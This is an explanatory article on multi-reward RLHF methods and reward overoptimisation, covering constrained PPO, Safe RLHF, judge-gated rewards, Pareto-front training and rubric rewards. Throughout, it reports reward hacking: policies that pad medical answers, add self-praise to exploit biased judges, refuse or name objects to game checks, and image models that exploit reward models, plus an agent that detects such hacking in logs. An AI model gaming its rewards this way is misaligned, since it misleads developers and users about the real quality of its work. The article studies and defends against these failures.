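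Changing ξ-PPO's targets by 10% in either direction lowered quality. With lower targets, quality rose faster at first but levelled off too soon. With higher ones, the KL term had little influence on the policy, which pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. These changes were large, since 10% of the target for intent covers most of its range in the plots of the single-reward runs (about 0.44 to 0.50). The experiment shows that badly wrong targets do harm, but it provides little evidence about small errors. The joint proxy points also gave better results than the separate ones.

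The team then trained PPO and ξ-PPO for three times as long, with three runs of each. PPO used the weights that had been best for the original training length. ξ-PPO, which keeps adjusting its weights, maintained quality better, but one of its three runs became unstable after about twice the original training time, when METEOR fell below its target and quality dropped too.

### Searching for the targets in a single run

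Finding proxy points took ten training runs, so Moskovitz and colleagues also tried to find them during a single run with the Nelder-Mead method, which searches without gradients. With two rewards, the method keeps three pairs of targets, which form a triangle. It trains the policy towards each pair, measures quality, then replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. If the worst pair is (0.19, 0.44) and the others are (0.21, 0.46) and (0.22, 0.45), the midpoint is (0.215, 0.455) and the next pair to try is (0.24, 0.47). Further rules stretch or shrink the triangle, depending on the result.

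The search produced good policies in 256,000 training steps, compared with about 1.4 million for PPO or ξ-PPO, including their preliminary runs. It was less reliable at finding the best targets. One run settled on a local peak of the fitted surface, and another passed through a high-quality region without measuring it. The range of reachable targets was also small, so one of the first three pairs may already have been good. The team started the search near the untrained model's scores because random starting points led to targets the policy couldn't reach.

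Another experiment added a third reward, BLEU, which also measures word overlap. The search again beat PPO, using a third of the training steps. But BLEU was also one of the six metrics in the quality score, so this test is weaker evidence about rewards that are separate from the quality measure.

The study's main weakness is that quality score. The team chose its metrics so that overoptimisation would appear, and says the score does not model human preferences. In one conversation, a patient describes a sore throat and a doctor offers an examination. The patient's real reply is "Ok, go ahead", but ξ-PPO's patient asks the doctor, "What is your condition? Do you have any fever?" This reply got 0.70, the best score of the six methods. PPO-SAT's reply, which asks for a name and then repeats the word "Moth", still got 0.60. The results therefore support using the method to hold rewards at chosen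 values, but not yet to produce text that people prefer.

The method also needs repeated measurements of quality during training. Measurements from people are expensive, and errors in those from a reference judge carry over into the targets. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method as a baseline with a learned reward model, and located the proxy point with a gold model. That experiment had only one reward, so it did not test the method on several rewards together.

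### Limiting harm instead of maximising safety

A constraint can also express a requirement the developer sets in advance. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The policy maximises the helpfulness reward while keeping its average cost below a threshold.

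A threshold needs a meaningful zero, which ordinary Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. The cost model therefore learns from safety labels as well as comparisons. Training pushes its scores above zero for harmful responses and below zero for harmless ones.

The multiplier λ, which sets how much cost counts against helpfulness, follows the rule

log(new λ) = log(old λ) + α × λ × (average cost − threshold)

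In the last of three rounds, α was 0.04, λ started at 1 and the cost threshold was −3. An average cost of −1 would raise λ to about 1.08, and an average of −5 would lower it to about 0.92. Once the policy is safe enough, training therefore gives more weight to helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their test prompts, many of which were designed to provoke such answers. After three rounds of training, the rate fell to 2.45%, and people also rated the answers as more helpful. The constraint was only one cause of the improvement, because each round added new judgements and the later rounds added new attacks. Comparing the learned multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, tests the constraint more directly. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the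 other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the learned multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

The threshold limits harm, but the policy can still overoptimise the helpfulness reward as far as the KL penalty allows. The average can also hide serious failures. If 90% of responses have a cost of −4 and 10% have a cost of +6, the average is −3 and the policy meets the threshold. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later methods with stricter conditions. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the policy is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of its average.

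### Checking each response

Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, avoid averages and multipliers by checking every response. Their method, from Meta, divides prompts into tasks such as chat, programming and resisting harmful requests. For each task, the developer chooses a reward model, a KL limit and a set of judges, which are programs or language models that pass or fail a response. Several tasks can share a reward model. A response that fails any judge gets zero. One that passes them all gets

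σ(r − r_baseline) × max(1 − log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] / KL limit, 0)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and r_baseline is the reward model's score for a reference answer to the same prompt. The first factor is the probability that the response beats the reference answer, so it can't exceed 1 however high the raw score is. The second falls to zero as the response uses up its KL limit. A response that scores 2 points above the reference answer and has used a quarter of its limit gets 0.88 × 0.75 = 0.66.

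The team trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on five tasks at once, using three reward models. The table gives scores on two programming tests, with and without four worked examples in the prompt:

| Test | Before | PPO | With judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, no examples | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| MBPP, no examples | 0.51 | 0.002 | 0.63 |
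| MBPP, four examples | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Xu and colleagues describe PPO's collapse as severe reward hacking. The policy could evidently still program, since it did well when the prompt included examples. Training on the reward model had probably changed how the policy answered prompts without examples.

PPO also used a single reward model for all tasks, so the table alone doesn't show what the judges contributed. When the team removed only the judges, scores without examples began to fall after about 180 of the 600 training steps. The bounded reward and KL limit therefore didn't prevent the decline on their own, but adding the judges, which ran the code against tests, did.

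This approach depends on knowing in advance how each reward model fails, because a judge catches only the faults it checks for. Some trade-offs also remain. In the version with the best programming scores, needless refusals fell from 16% to 4% of harmless prompts, but safety violations rose from 3% to 5% of adversarial prompts.

### Constraints in newer training methods

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a Lagrangian method for GRPO. It computes a separate advantage for each reward, multiplies the advantages of the constrained rewards by their multipliers, and adds them to the main reward's advantage. If a reward's target is 0.9, its average is 0.8 and the step size is 0.5, its multiplier rises by 0.05. A reward with a small multiplier has little influence here, even in a group where no other reward varies, because no later division cancels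 the multiplier.

Any such rule needs targets that the policy can reach. If the target for correctness is 95% but the model never gets above 80%, the multiplier on correctness keeps growing until the other rewards hardly matter. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore set its correctness targets by model size, at 75% for 1.5 billion parameters, 90% for 3 billion and 95% for 7 billion. The policies met these targets on the training data, and their performance shifted slightly on the test set.

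Multipliers can also react too late, as in the maths runs of Li and colleagues, where a Lagrangian version never recovered from guessing. According to *LOCU* (2026), the gradients of several constraints may cancel out or reinforce each other, and results depend more on the multipliers' starting values and tuning as constraints are added. This is a serious drawback for a developer with ten rewards, since much of the appeal of multipliers was avoiding the tuning of weights.

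Another weakness is that the standard guarantee covers only the average of the policies and multipliers seen during training. The final policy, which the developer uses, may still be oscillating around its targets. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) offers a method with a guarantee for the final policy. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty.

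Length suits this approach well because a budget sets its limit, so there is no need to search for a proxy point. *LACONIC* (2026) limits the average number of tokens across prompts, so a hard problem can use more than an easy one. In the standard Lagrangian form, a response of length L loses λ × (L − B)/B points, where B is the budget and λ is the penalty weight. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and λ at 0.5, a 1,500-token answer loses 0.25 points.

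Constraints do not fix the rewards. Singha (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward.

### Soft limits

A developer can also make each reward flatten out as it rises, which needs no multipliers. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replace each reward r with

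log σ(r − r_ref)

where r_ref is the score of a response that is good enough for that prompt. Well below the reference, one more point of r adds almost one point to the transformed score. At the reference it adds about half a point, and four points above it adds almost nothing.

Suppose two responses have the reward profiles (4, −2) and (1, 1), measured from the reference:

| Profile | Plain sum | Transformed scores | Transformed sum |
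|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −2) | 2 | −0.02 and −2.13 | −2.15 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | −0.31 and −0.31 | −0.63 |

The two responses have the same plain sum, but the balanced one has a higher transformed sum. If both were equally likely before training and the KL coefficient β is 1, the optimal policy for the transformed sum makes the balanced response about 4.6 times as likely as the other.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, σ(r − r_ref) is the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. The first response has a 98% chance of being preferred on one quality and a 12% chance on the other, so its chance of being preferred on both is 12%. The second has a 73% chance on each, or 53% on both. Adding the logarithms of these chances is equivalent to multiplying the chances, so the sum is higher for responses that are good in every respect. Multiplying them assumes that, for a given response, the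 judgement on one quality is independent of the judgement on the other.

The transform also reduces the incentive to make tiny improvements. If people would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time, training on the raw reward multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by about ten, while training on the transformed reward increases it by only about 1%. A reward model probably can't distinguish two such responses reliably, so the larger shift would mostly reflect the model's errors.

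Wang and colleagues tested the method with small reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness alone, the reference was the score of a stock refusal. For helpfulness alone, it was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's own scores on the same prompt. They used lower references when they combined the rewards, because meeting both goals is harder. A lower reference makes a reward flatten sooner, which shifts training towards the other reward. The references therefore serve the same purpose as weights.

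The transformed sum beat the best of nine fixed weightings at every KL distance tested. Its lead was largest far from the starting model, where the plain sum led to reward hacking. With single rewards, the transform also reduced the use of lists and of advice to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models scored too highly. The only judge for the combined rewards, which was also one of the two judges in the single-reward tests, was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors.

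The reference has to vary with the prompt. Applying the transform with a fixed reference of zero gave worse results than using the raw reward, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary for each prompt. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference.

Unlike a target, a soft limit does not pull a reward back after it passes its proxy point, because the transformed score still rises with the raw score. GRPO can also undo much of the flattening. If four responses score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference on the only reward that varies, their transformed scores differ by less than 0.02, but after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, their advantages are −1.64, +0.05, +0.68 and +0.91. Wang and colleagues used PPO, which avoided this problem. Dr. GRPO would avoid it too, because it leaves out the division.

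## Optimising towards a Pareto front instead of a sum

A developer who sets weights, gates or targets has to decide in advance how much of one quality to give up for another. Methods based on Pareto fronts postpone that decision. They train the policy towards outcomes in which no reward can rise without another falling, but do not rank those outcomes.

### Dominance, and what a weighted sum can miss

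Suppose four answers to the same question get these scores:

| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Sum, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Sum, weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

One answer dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. B dominates D, so D is not on the group's Pareto front. None of A, B and C dominates another, so these three form the front.

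No choice of weights gives B the highest score. Its weighted sum is always 0.5, and the better of A and C always scores at least 0.55. On a graph of the two rewards, B lies below the straight line from A to C, and maximising a weighted sum never selects a point below such a line. Maximising the minimum of the two scores, or their product, would select B.

Whether this matters depends on whether the developer wants high average rewards or balance within each answer. A policy that gives A half the time and C the other half averages 0.55 on both rewards, which is better than always giving B. A weighted sum therefore loses nothing on average, but every user gets an answer that scores much higher on one reward than on the other.

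A Pareto front also excludes fewer responses as the number of rewards grows. If the rewards are independent, one random response dominates another with probability 1/4 for two rewards, 1/16 for four and 1/1,024 for ten. Among 50 responses, the front then contains 4.5 on average with two rewards, about 19 with four and more than 47 with ten. Positive correlation between the rewards makes the front smaller, because correlated rewards tend to rank responses in the same order. Adding a reward that is pure noise makes the front larger, since a poor response that scores well on it by chance is no longer dominated.

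### Training several policies and combining them

To cover a whole front with weighted sums, a developer has to train a separate policy for every set of weights. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train only one policy per reward, all from the same starting model, and then average the policies' parameters:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two specialists. Moving λ from 0 to 1 shifts the behaviour gradually from one specialist to the other, with no further training. This works only if the specialists stay close to the model they started from. On two summarisation tasks with a 7-billion-parameter model, the averaged policies were about as good as policies trained separately on many weighted sums of the rewards. With an image generator and two models of aesthetic taste, the averaged models were better than the separately trained ones. Averages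 that gave the second specialist 10% or 20% of the weight even scored higher on the first specialist's reward than the first specialist did.

The main advantage against overoptimisation is that the developer can choose λ after training, with the help of a reference judge. The developer can also stop each specialist at a different point. Averaging may dilute the damage from a specialist that has learned to exploit its reward, but it can't repair that specialist. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that proxy rewards can be hacked. Their guarantee assumes that the averaged policies reach the front, and it applies only when the true reward is a weighted sum of the proxies.

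Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, extend DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons, to several rewards. Their method needs comparisons for one quality and a reward model for each of the others. With two qualities, the loss for each comparison is

−log σ([β × (c(winner) − c(loser)) − w₂ × (r₂(winner) − r₂(loser))] / w₁)

where c is log(π/π₀), the change in a response's log probability since the start of training, and r₂ is the score for the second quality. Suppose both weights are 0.5 and β is 0.5. People prefer A to B for helpfulness by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, but B scores two points higher for harmlessness. B then leads by half a point overall, and the best policy cuts the odds of A against B to 37% of their starting value.

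The method has the same optimum as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum and reaches it with about a third of the computation. The policy therefore learns any errors in r₂, as it would with the sum, and the KL coefficient β is the only protection against them. Each set of weights also needs its own training run, although the reward models can be reused.

### A separate target for every prompt

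In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the Pareto front during training. Their method, PG-OT, fine-tunes text-to-image models. It starts from the observation that the highest score a good image can get depends on the prompt. After 300 training steps, for example, average scores on one reward were 0.22, 0.14 and 0.30 for three prompts.

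Suppose the highest-scoring acceptable image gets 0.8 for one prompt and 0.6 for another, and the developer sets a target of 0.7 for both. The policy can reach the target with an acceptable image on the first prompt, but only unacceptable images reach it on the second. Changing the weights doesn't help, because the highest weighted sum an acceptable image can get also depends on the prompt.

The argument doesn't quite fit the loss that Ba and colleagues criticise, which is a constant C minus the weighted sum of the rewards. Changing C, even separately for each prompt, has no effect on the update. The problem with this loss is that it always pushes the policy towards a higher sum. A loss such as the squared distance to a target stops pushing once the policy reaches the target, so it matters whether the target is reachable.

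PG-OT sets its targets by generating 50 images for each prompt with the starting model, scoring them on every reward, and keeping the ones that no other image dominates. With a single reward, the target would be the best of 50 images. Choosing the best of 50 gives a KL divergence of 2.9 nats by the earlier formula, so at this stage the policy is trained only towards results that the starting model can already produce occasionally. This target is cautious, but if a reward model overrates some kind of bad image, the best of 50 may already be an image of that kind.

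### The transport step

During training, the policy generates new images for a prompt, and PG-OT matches the ones that fall short of the front to points on it. It uses optimal transport, a mathematical method for moving one set of points onto another at the lowest total cost. The cost to minimise is

sum over all pairs of γ(j, m) × ‖R(xⱼ) − Fₘ‖²

where R(xⱼ) is the reward profile of image j, Fₘ is a point on the front, and γ(j, m) is the share of image j that goes to point m. All images have the same total share to give, and all front points receive the same total.

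Take a front with two points and two new images. The table gives the squared distances:

| New image | Front point (0.9, 0.5) | Front point (0.5, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| X (0.40, 0.20) | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Y (0.45, 0.30) | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Both images are closer to the first point. But both points must receive a share, and the cheapest way to arrange that is to send X to the first and Y to the second, at a total of 0.70 instead of 0.74. This keeps the policy from moving all its images towards whichever part of the front is easiest to reach. (The actual method adds a term that lets each image split its share between points.)

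Training then updates the policy to shorten these distances by backpropagating gradients from the reward models through the generated image. In this form, the method needs rewards with a usable gradient, which rules out most programs that only check an answer.

Squared distance depends on the scale of each reward, as a plain sum does. For images of the same prompt, one reward model's scores varied at least a hundred times as much as another's. Without rescaling, the first model's scores would determine almost every match.

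Later in training, PG-OT stops using the stored fronts. It pools the images that many processors generate for a prompt and moves each image towards those that dominate it. If an image scores (0.4, 0.4) and two others score (0.6, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8), the loss pulls it towards their average, (0.55, 0.65). No matching is needed because only one image is moving. The targets rise as the policy improves, so training loses the protection that came from the starting model's own images.

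### Removing reward models that fail

For this reason, Ba and colleagues use only strong reward models in the later stage. Of the four they began with, CLIP and ICT measure how well an image matches its prompt, and HPS and HP predict which image people prefer. On two datasets of human choices, CLIP picked the preferred image 60.3% of the time, HPS 72.9%, ICT 87.6% and HP 88.5%. The team developed ICT, HP and one of the two datasets in earlier work, so the scores for ICT and HP may be inflated.

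The rewards can conflict. After 400 steps of training only on CLIP, the average CLIP score had risen by 7.3% and ICT by 6.2%, but HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP by 4.4%.

GPT-4o inspected the images every 100 steps to find failing rewards. It compared them with examples of the damage that each reward model typically causes, such as pixelated texture for CLIP or garish colours and vertical stripes for HPS. It removed HPS at step 200 and CLIP at step 600, and each time training went back 100 steps. From step 800, the policy trained on ICT and HP alone with the moving targets. On 200 test samples, GPT-4o agreed with human experts 90.5% of the time, and its inspections made up 0.4% of the cost of training.

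HPS failed 400 steps before CLIP although it was the more accurate of the two, so accuracy on a fixed dataset only roughly predicted which reward would fail first. It is also uncertain whether HPS caused the hacking attributed to it. Ba and colleagues list the scores for one prompt in a run where experts saw HPS-induced hacking from step 200. Between steps 100 and 500, the HPS score fell from 0.256 to 0.224, while ICT rose from 0.78 to 0.87. A policy that exploits HPS should raise its HPS score, so either this prompt was untypical or the experts recognised the style of the damage but misidentified its cause.

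### How well PG-OT works

The next table compares each trained model's images with the starting model's images for the same prompts. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which human judges preferred PG-OT to the model in that row. In the weighted sum, the weights of ICT, HP, CLIP and HPS were in the ratio 2:3:2:3.

| Training | Better on both ICT and HP | Better on all four | Worse on all four | PG-OT preferred |
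|---|---|---|---|---|
| HP only | 36.2% | 13.7% | 4.1% | 61.3% |
| HPS only | 20.8% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 74.2% |
| Weighted sum | 28.3% | 13.4% | 2.6% | 79.6% |
| Rewarded soup, equal shares | 27.0% | 11.2% | 3.7% | 74.2% |
| Separate targets, no transport | 28.3% | 10.8% | 6.7% | 68.8% |
| PG-OT | 48.0% | 17.1% | 2.4% | – |

PG-OT leads in every column, by about 12 percentage points in the first and 3 in the second. It also had the highest average on five of seven reward models, three of which were not used in training. On CLIP, its images had a win rate of only 43.6% against the starting model's, as one would expect after CLIP's removal.

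PG-OT's human win rate was nearly 80% against the weighted sum, 76.3% against the untrained model, and only 61.3% against training on HP alone. The first two figures are similar, so the weighted sum may have left the images no better than before training. Ten people judged images for 300 prompts, but all the reported win rates are exact multiples of 1/93, which suggests that each is based on 93 comparisons. If so, the margin of error on the 61.3% is about 10 points, and PG-OT's lead over training on a single good reward is barely established.

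The comparison also doesn't show how much of the gain comes from using the Pareto front. PG-OT ended up training on the two strongest rewards, ICT and HP, while the weighted sums kept all four throughout. A weighted sum of just those two would have been a fairer test, but the paper doesn't include one.

Its ablations suggest that removing weak rewards mattered a great deal. With the stored fronts but no removal, 7.4% of images improved on all four rewards. Adding the removal step doubled that to 14.9%, and adding the later stage with moving targets raised it to 17.1%. The benefit of transport is less clear, because the version without it improved 18.2% of images on both ICT and HP in one table and 28.3% in another, although the two rows appear to describe the same run and their other figures are identical.

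### When the better-scoring image is worse

A Pareto front consists of the best outcomes according to the proxies. If a proxy is wrong, or no reward measures a quality that matters, the front can include bad responses and exclude good ones. Li and colleagues likewise object that being Pareto optimal among the proxies is not enough when the true reward is unknown.

For *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of images for the same prompt, one clean and one visibly distorted, and scored them with several reward models. These included GDino, an object detector, and ORM, which checks whether the image matches the prompt. The scores for a prompt about rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair were as follows.

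| Image | HPS | GDino | ORM | ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.329 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.755 |
| Distorted | 0.336 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.269 |

On the first three rewards, the distorted image dominates the clean one, so a method that moves each image towards those that dominate it would train the policy to produce the distortion. The same is true of all four pairs for which the paper prints scores. Those pairs are illustrations, but the results for the full set are similar. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 of 202 pairs, which is close to chance, and GDino gave both images the same score in 143.

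Hong and colleagues also trained a small image generator on these rewards. With HPS alone, the images became vivid and oversaturated and matched their prompts less well. With GDino or ORM alone, the scenes became simple and centred on single objects. Training on HPS and GDino together gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the colours remained unnatural. Every version produced distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs or merged bodies. Combining rewards therefore helped where one reward offset another's bias, but it did not fix the distortions, which none of the rewards detected.

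The remedy was to add the missing quality. The team took about 200 example images and automatically refined the wording of a question to a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, asking whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The resulting score, ArtifactReward, ranked the clean image higher in 80% of pairs. The table shows what happened when they added it to the training rewards, with GPT-4o judging the results:

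| Training rewards | Match to prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.596 |
| The same with ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.521 |
| Four rewards from an earlier recipe | 0.337 | 0.495 | 0.568 |
| The same with ArtifactReward | 0.344 | 0.558 | 0.520 |

Realism rose more than the other scores changed, and aesthetics fell, partly because the colours became less exaggerated. Even a set of four rewards had not included ArtifactReward. With a larger, 7-billion-parameter generator, training on HPS alone lowered realism from 0.547 to 0.475, and adding ArtifactReward raised it to 0.661. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, about 1% for the two combinations in the table.

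### An extra reward needs a reliable check

Adding a reward for a missing quality can also backfire. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared three rewards for training models to answer questions about images, including some questions they should refuse. The first reward depended only on the form of the response and made refusing an easy way to score. The second also compared keywords with a reference answer. The third added a keyword check for mentions of visual evidence.

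A large judge model then classified 42.6% of a 2-billion-parameter policy's responses as reward hacking under the first reward, 25.5% under the second and 27.7% under the third. On ambiguous questions the rates were 48.1%, 30.6% and 36.7%. The evidence check therefore increased hacking, because a policy can name plausible objects without using the picture. In a separate test on charts, replacing the keywords with a vision-language judge reduced hacking. But the same judge also carried out the final evaluation, so the policy may partly have learned to score well with it.

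Larger models hacked less. Under the first reward, the hacking rate fell to 18.3% for the model with 32 billion parameters, but the judge still rated 54.9% of that model's responses as worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning. Under the second reward, the judge rated 26.4% as worse.

### The front in language-model training

PG-OT did badly when Li and colleagues adapted it for their maths experiments. With the brevity reward, the 4-billion-parameter policy solved 20.3% of problems in at least one of four attempts, slightly fewer than with the plain sum. With the reward for negative answers, it solved 4.0%, within a fraction of a point of the result with the plain sum. Two Llama models also collapsed with that reward.

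The adaptation changed most of the method. It computed the front from the responses in each GRPO group, whereas the original stores a front for each prompt before training. It standardised each reward within the group, then scored each response as the negative of its squared distance to the nearest point on the front. GRPO used this score as an ordinary reward, so no gradients passed through the reward models. The adaptation also had no judge to remove a failing reward.

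With rewards of 0 or 1, such a front can't protect correctness. If no response in a group is both right and short, a long right answer and a short wrong one are both on the front, and both get the highest score. If no response is right, the short wrong answers make up the whole front. When one response is both right and short, it is the only point on the front, and a response that misses a reward earned by a share p of the group loses 1/(p(1 − p)) points. This penalty is smallest when half the group earns the reward, and it grows as the reward becomes rarer or more common. In a group of eight with one answer that is right and short, one that is right but long, and six that are short but wrong, the long right answer loses 9.1 points and each short wrong one loses only 5.3.

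The result is good evidence against using a Pareto front on its own when one reward matters more than the others. It is weaker evidence about the complete PG-OT, because a judge that inspected the responses every 100 steps would probably have noticed the nine-token guesses and dropped the brevity reward. By then, though, the policy might already have been hard to recover without returning to an earlier checkpoint.

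## Training on rubrics with many criteria

Rubrics usually have more reward dimensions than any other kind of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, for example, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical rubrics with 8 to 67 criteria per question, about 30 on average. Developers use rubrics for tasks without a single right answer, such as giving medical advice. Each prompt usually has its own rubric, and a judge model marks each criterion as met or not met.

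*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) turns these marks into a training reward with a weighted sum. Some criteria describe behaviour to avoid and have negative weights. If w is the weight of a criterion, a common formula is

reward = (sum of w for wanted features present + sum of |w| for unwanted features absent) / (sum of |w| for all criteria)

Another version subtracts the weights of any unwanted features. For a given prompt, the two versions differ only by a constant and a scale factor, so GRPO gives the same advantages under both, unless the developer sets negative totals to zero.

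### How easy criteria make up for a critical one

Suppose a parent writes that their baby has a fever, and a judge marks two answers against this invented rubric:

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that a baby under three months with a fever needs urgent care | 10 | Met | Not met |
| Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | 5 | Met | Met |
| Says when to see a doctor if the fever lasts | 3 | Met | Met |
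| Recommends aspirin | −5 | Avoided | Avoided |
| Explains how to take a temperature | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends fluids | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Recommends light clothing | 3 | Not met | Met |
| Lists common causes | 3 | Not met | Met |

The short answer scores 23/35, or 0.66, and the long one scores 25/35, or 0.71. The long answer loses only 10 points for leaving out the most important advice, and it gains 12 from the four easy criteria at the bottom. The short answer would win only if the urgent-care criterion had a weight above 12, or above 24 if there were eight such easy criteria.

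In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a model trained on a weighted sum replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The reply failed both criteria that physicians had written for this case, one of which requires that the referral to a doctor not be buried in a long text.

### Errors by the judge

A policy can also score well because the judge applies the rubric wrongly. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) measured this separately from faults in the rubric itself. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model on 12,519 medical prompts and another on 19,806 science prompts. They ran each training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three more-capable models from different companies served as reference judges. On the starting model's answers,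 the weak judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed with the majority on 92.1% of criteria in both fields.

Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three reference judges rejected:

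| Prompts | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak judge, most of the apparent late progress was therefore false. Part of the rise may be harmless, because the model writes new answers for each check. Some criteria therefore switch between met and unmet by chance, and these make up more of the new credits once real progress slows. But quality also fell somewhat. In the medical run with the weak judge, the reference judges' score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450, while the weak judge's score kept rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the run's score also rose from 0.214 to 0.293 and then fell to 0.277, whereas the run with the strong judge ended at 0.316.

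A larger policy did not solve the problem. With the weak judge, the share of false new credits rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters.

Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer satisfied only some of them. For example, the judge might accept a bare list when the criterion asked for three items, each with an explanation. In 35%, the judge credited a point that the answer only implied or did not support as required. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related claim or a mere mention of the topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of the three types were nearly the same for both.

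Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore added biases one at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on either medical or instruction-following prompts. One judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second added 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature. The four features tested were certain words, good wishes to the reader, praise of the answer itself and a particular layout.

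Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and task, where the total score kept rising while the rubric score stalled or fell. The model trained on medical prompts with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 when trained without a bonus.

Hacking began at step 68 for good wishes in medical answers, but not until steps 460 and 478 for self-praise in the two tasks. In the first 60 steps, good wishes were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, while self-praise was more common in bad ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task makes features that accompany good answers more common, so the policy learns sooner to exploit the bonus for them. The six runs fit this explanation but are too few to confirm it.

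They also built a language-model agent that searches training logs for hacking. It reads the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, compares early answers with late ones, and narrows down when a shortcut appeared. It detected hacking in all six runs. Its estimate of when hacking began was within 16 steps in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Monitors that read each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Every run in this comparison contained hacking, so it does not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

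### Faults that the rubric doesn't mention

Even a perfect judge can't penalise a fault that no criterion covers. To look for such faults, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the three reference judges compare its answers with the starting model's. When the judges used the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the starting model on 78.4%. They also rated each quality from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

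| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Training with the weak judge lowered the overall rating by about twice as much.

The instructions to the judges may explain part of this result. The judges were told to pay special attention to false claims and to score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it favours the starting model's short answers, and no people compared the two sets. The result also depended on the choice of prompts, as the overall rating fell by only 0.24 on HealthBench prompts.

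The rubrics suggest that the answers may have grown because most of the weight was on things to include. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 of the rubrics. Things to include, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, had 90.2% of the weight, and things to avoid, such as false statements, had 8.6%. After training, the answers included 42.5% of the things to include, up from 27.6% before. The share included rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The answers avoided 49.6% of the things to avoid, down slightly from 51.6%.

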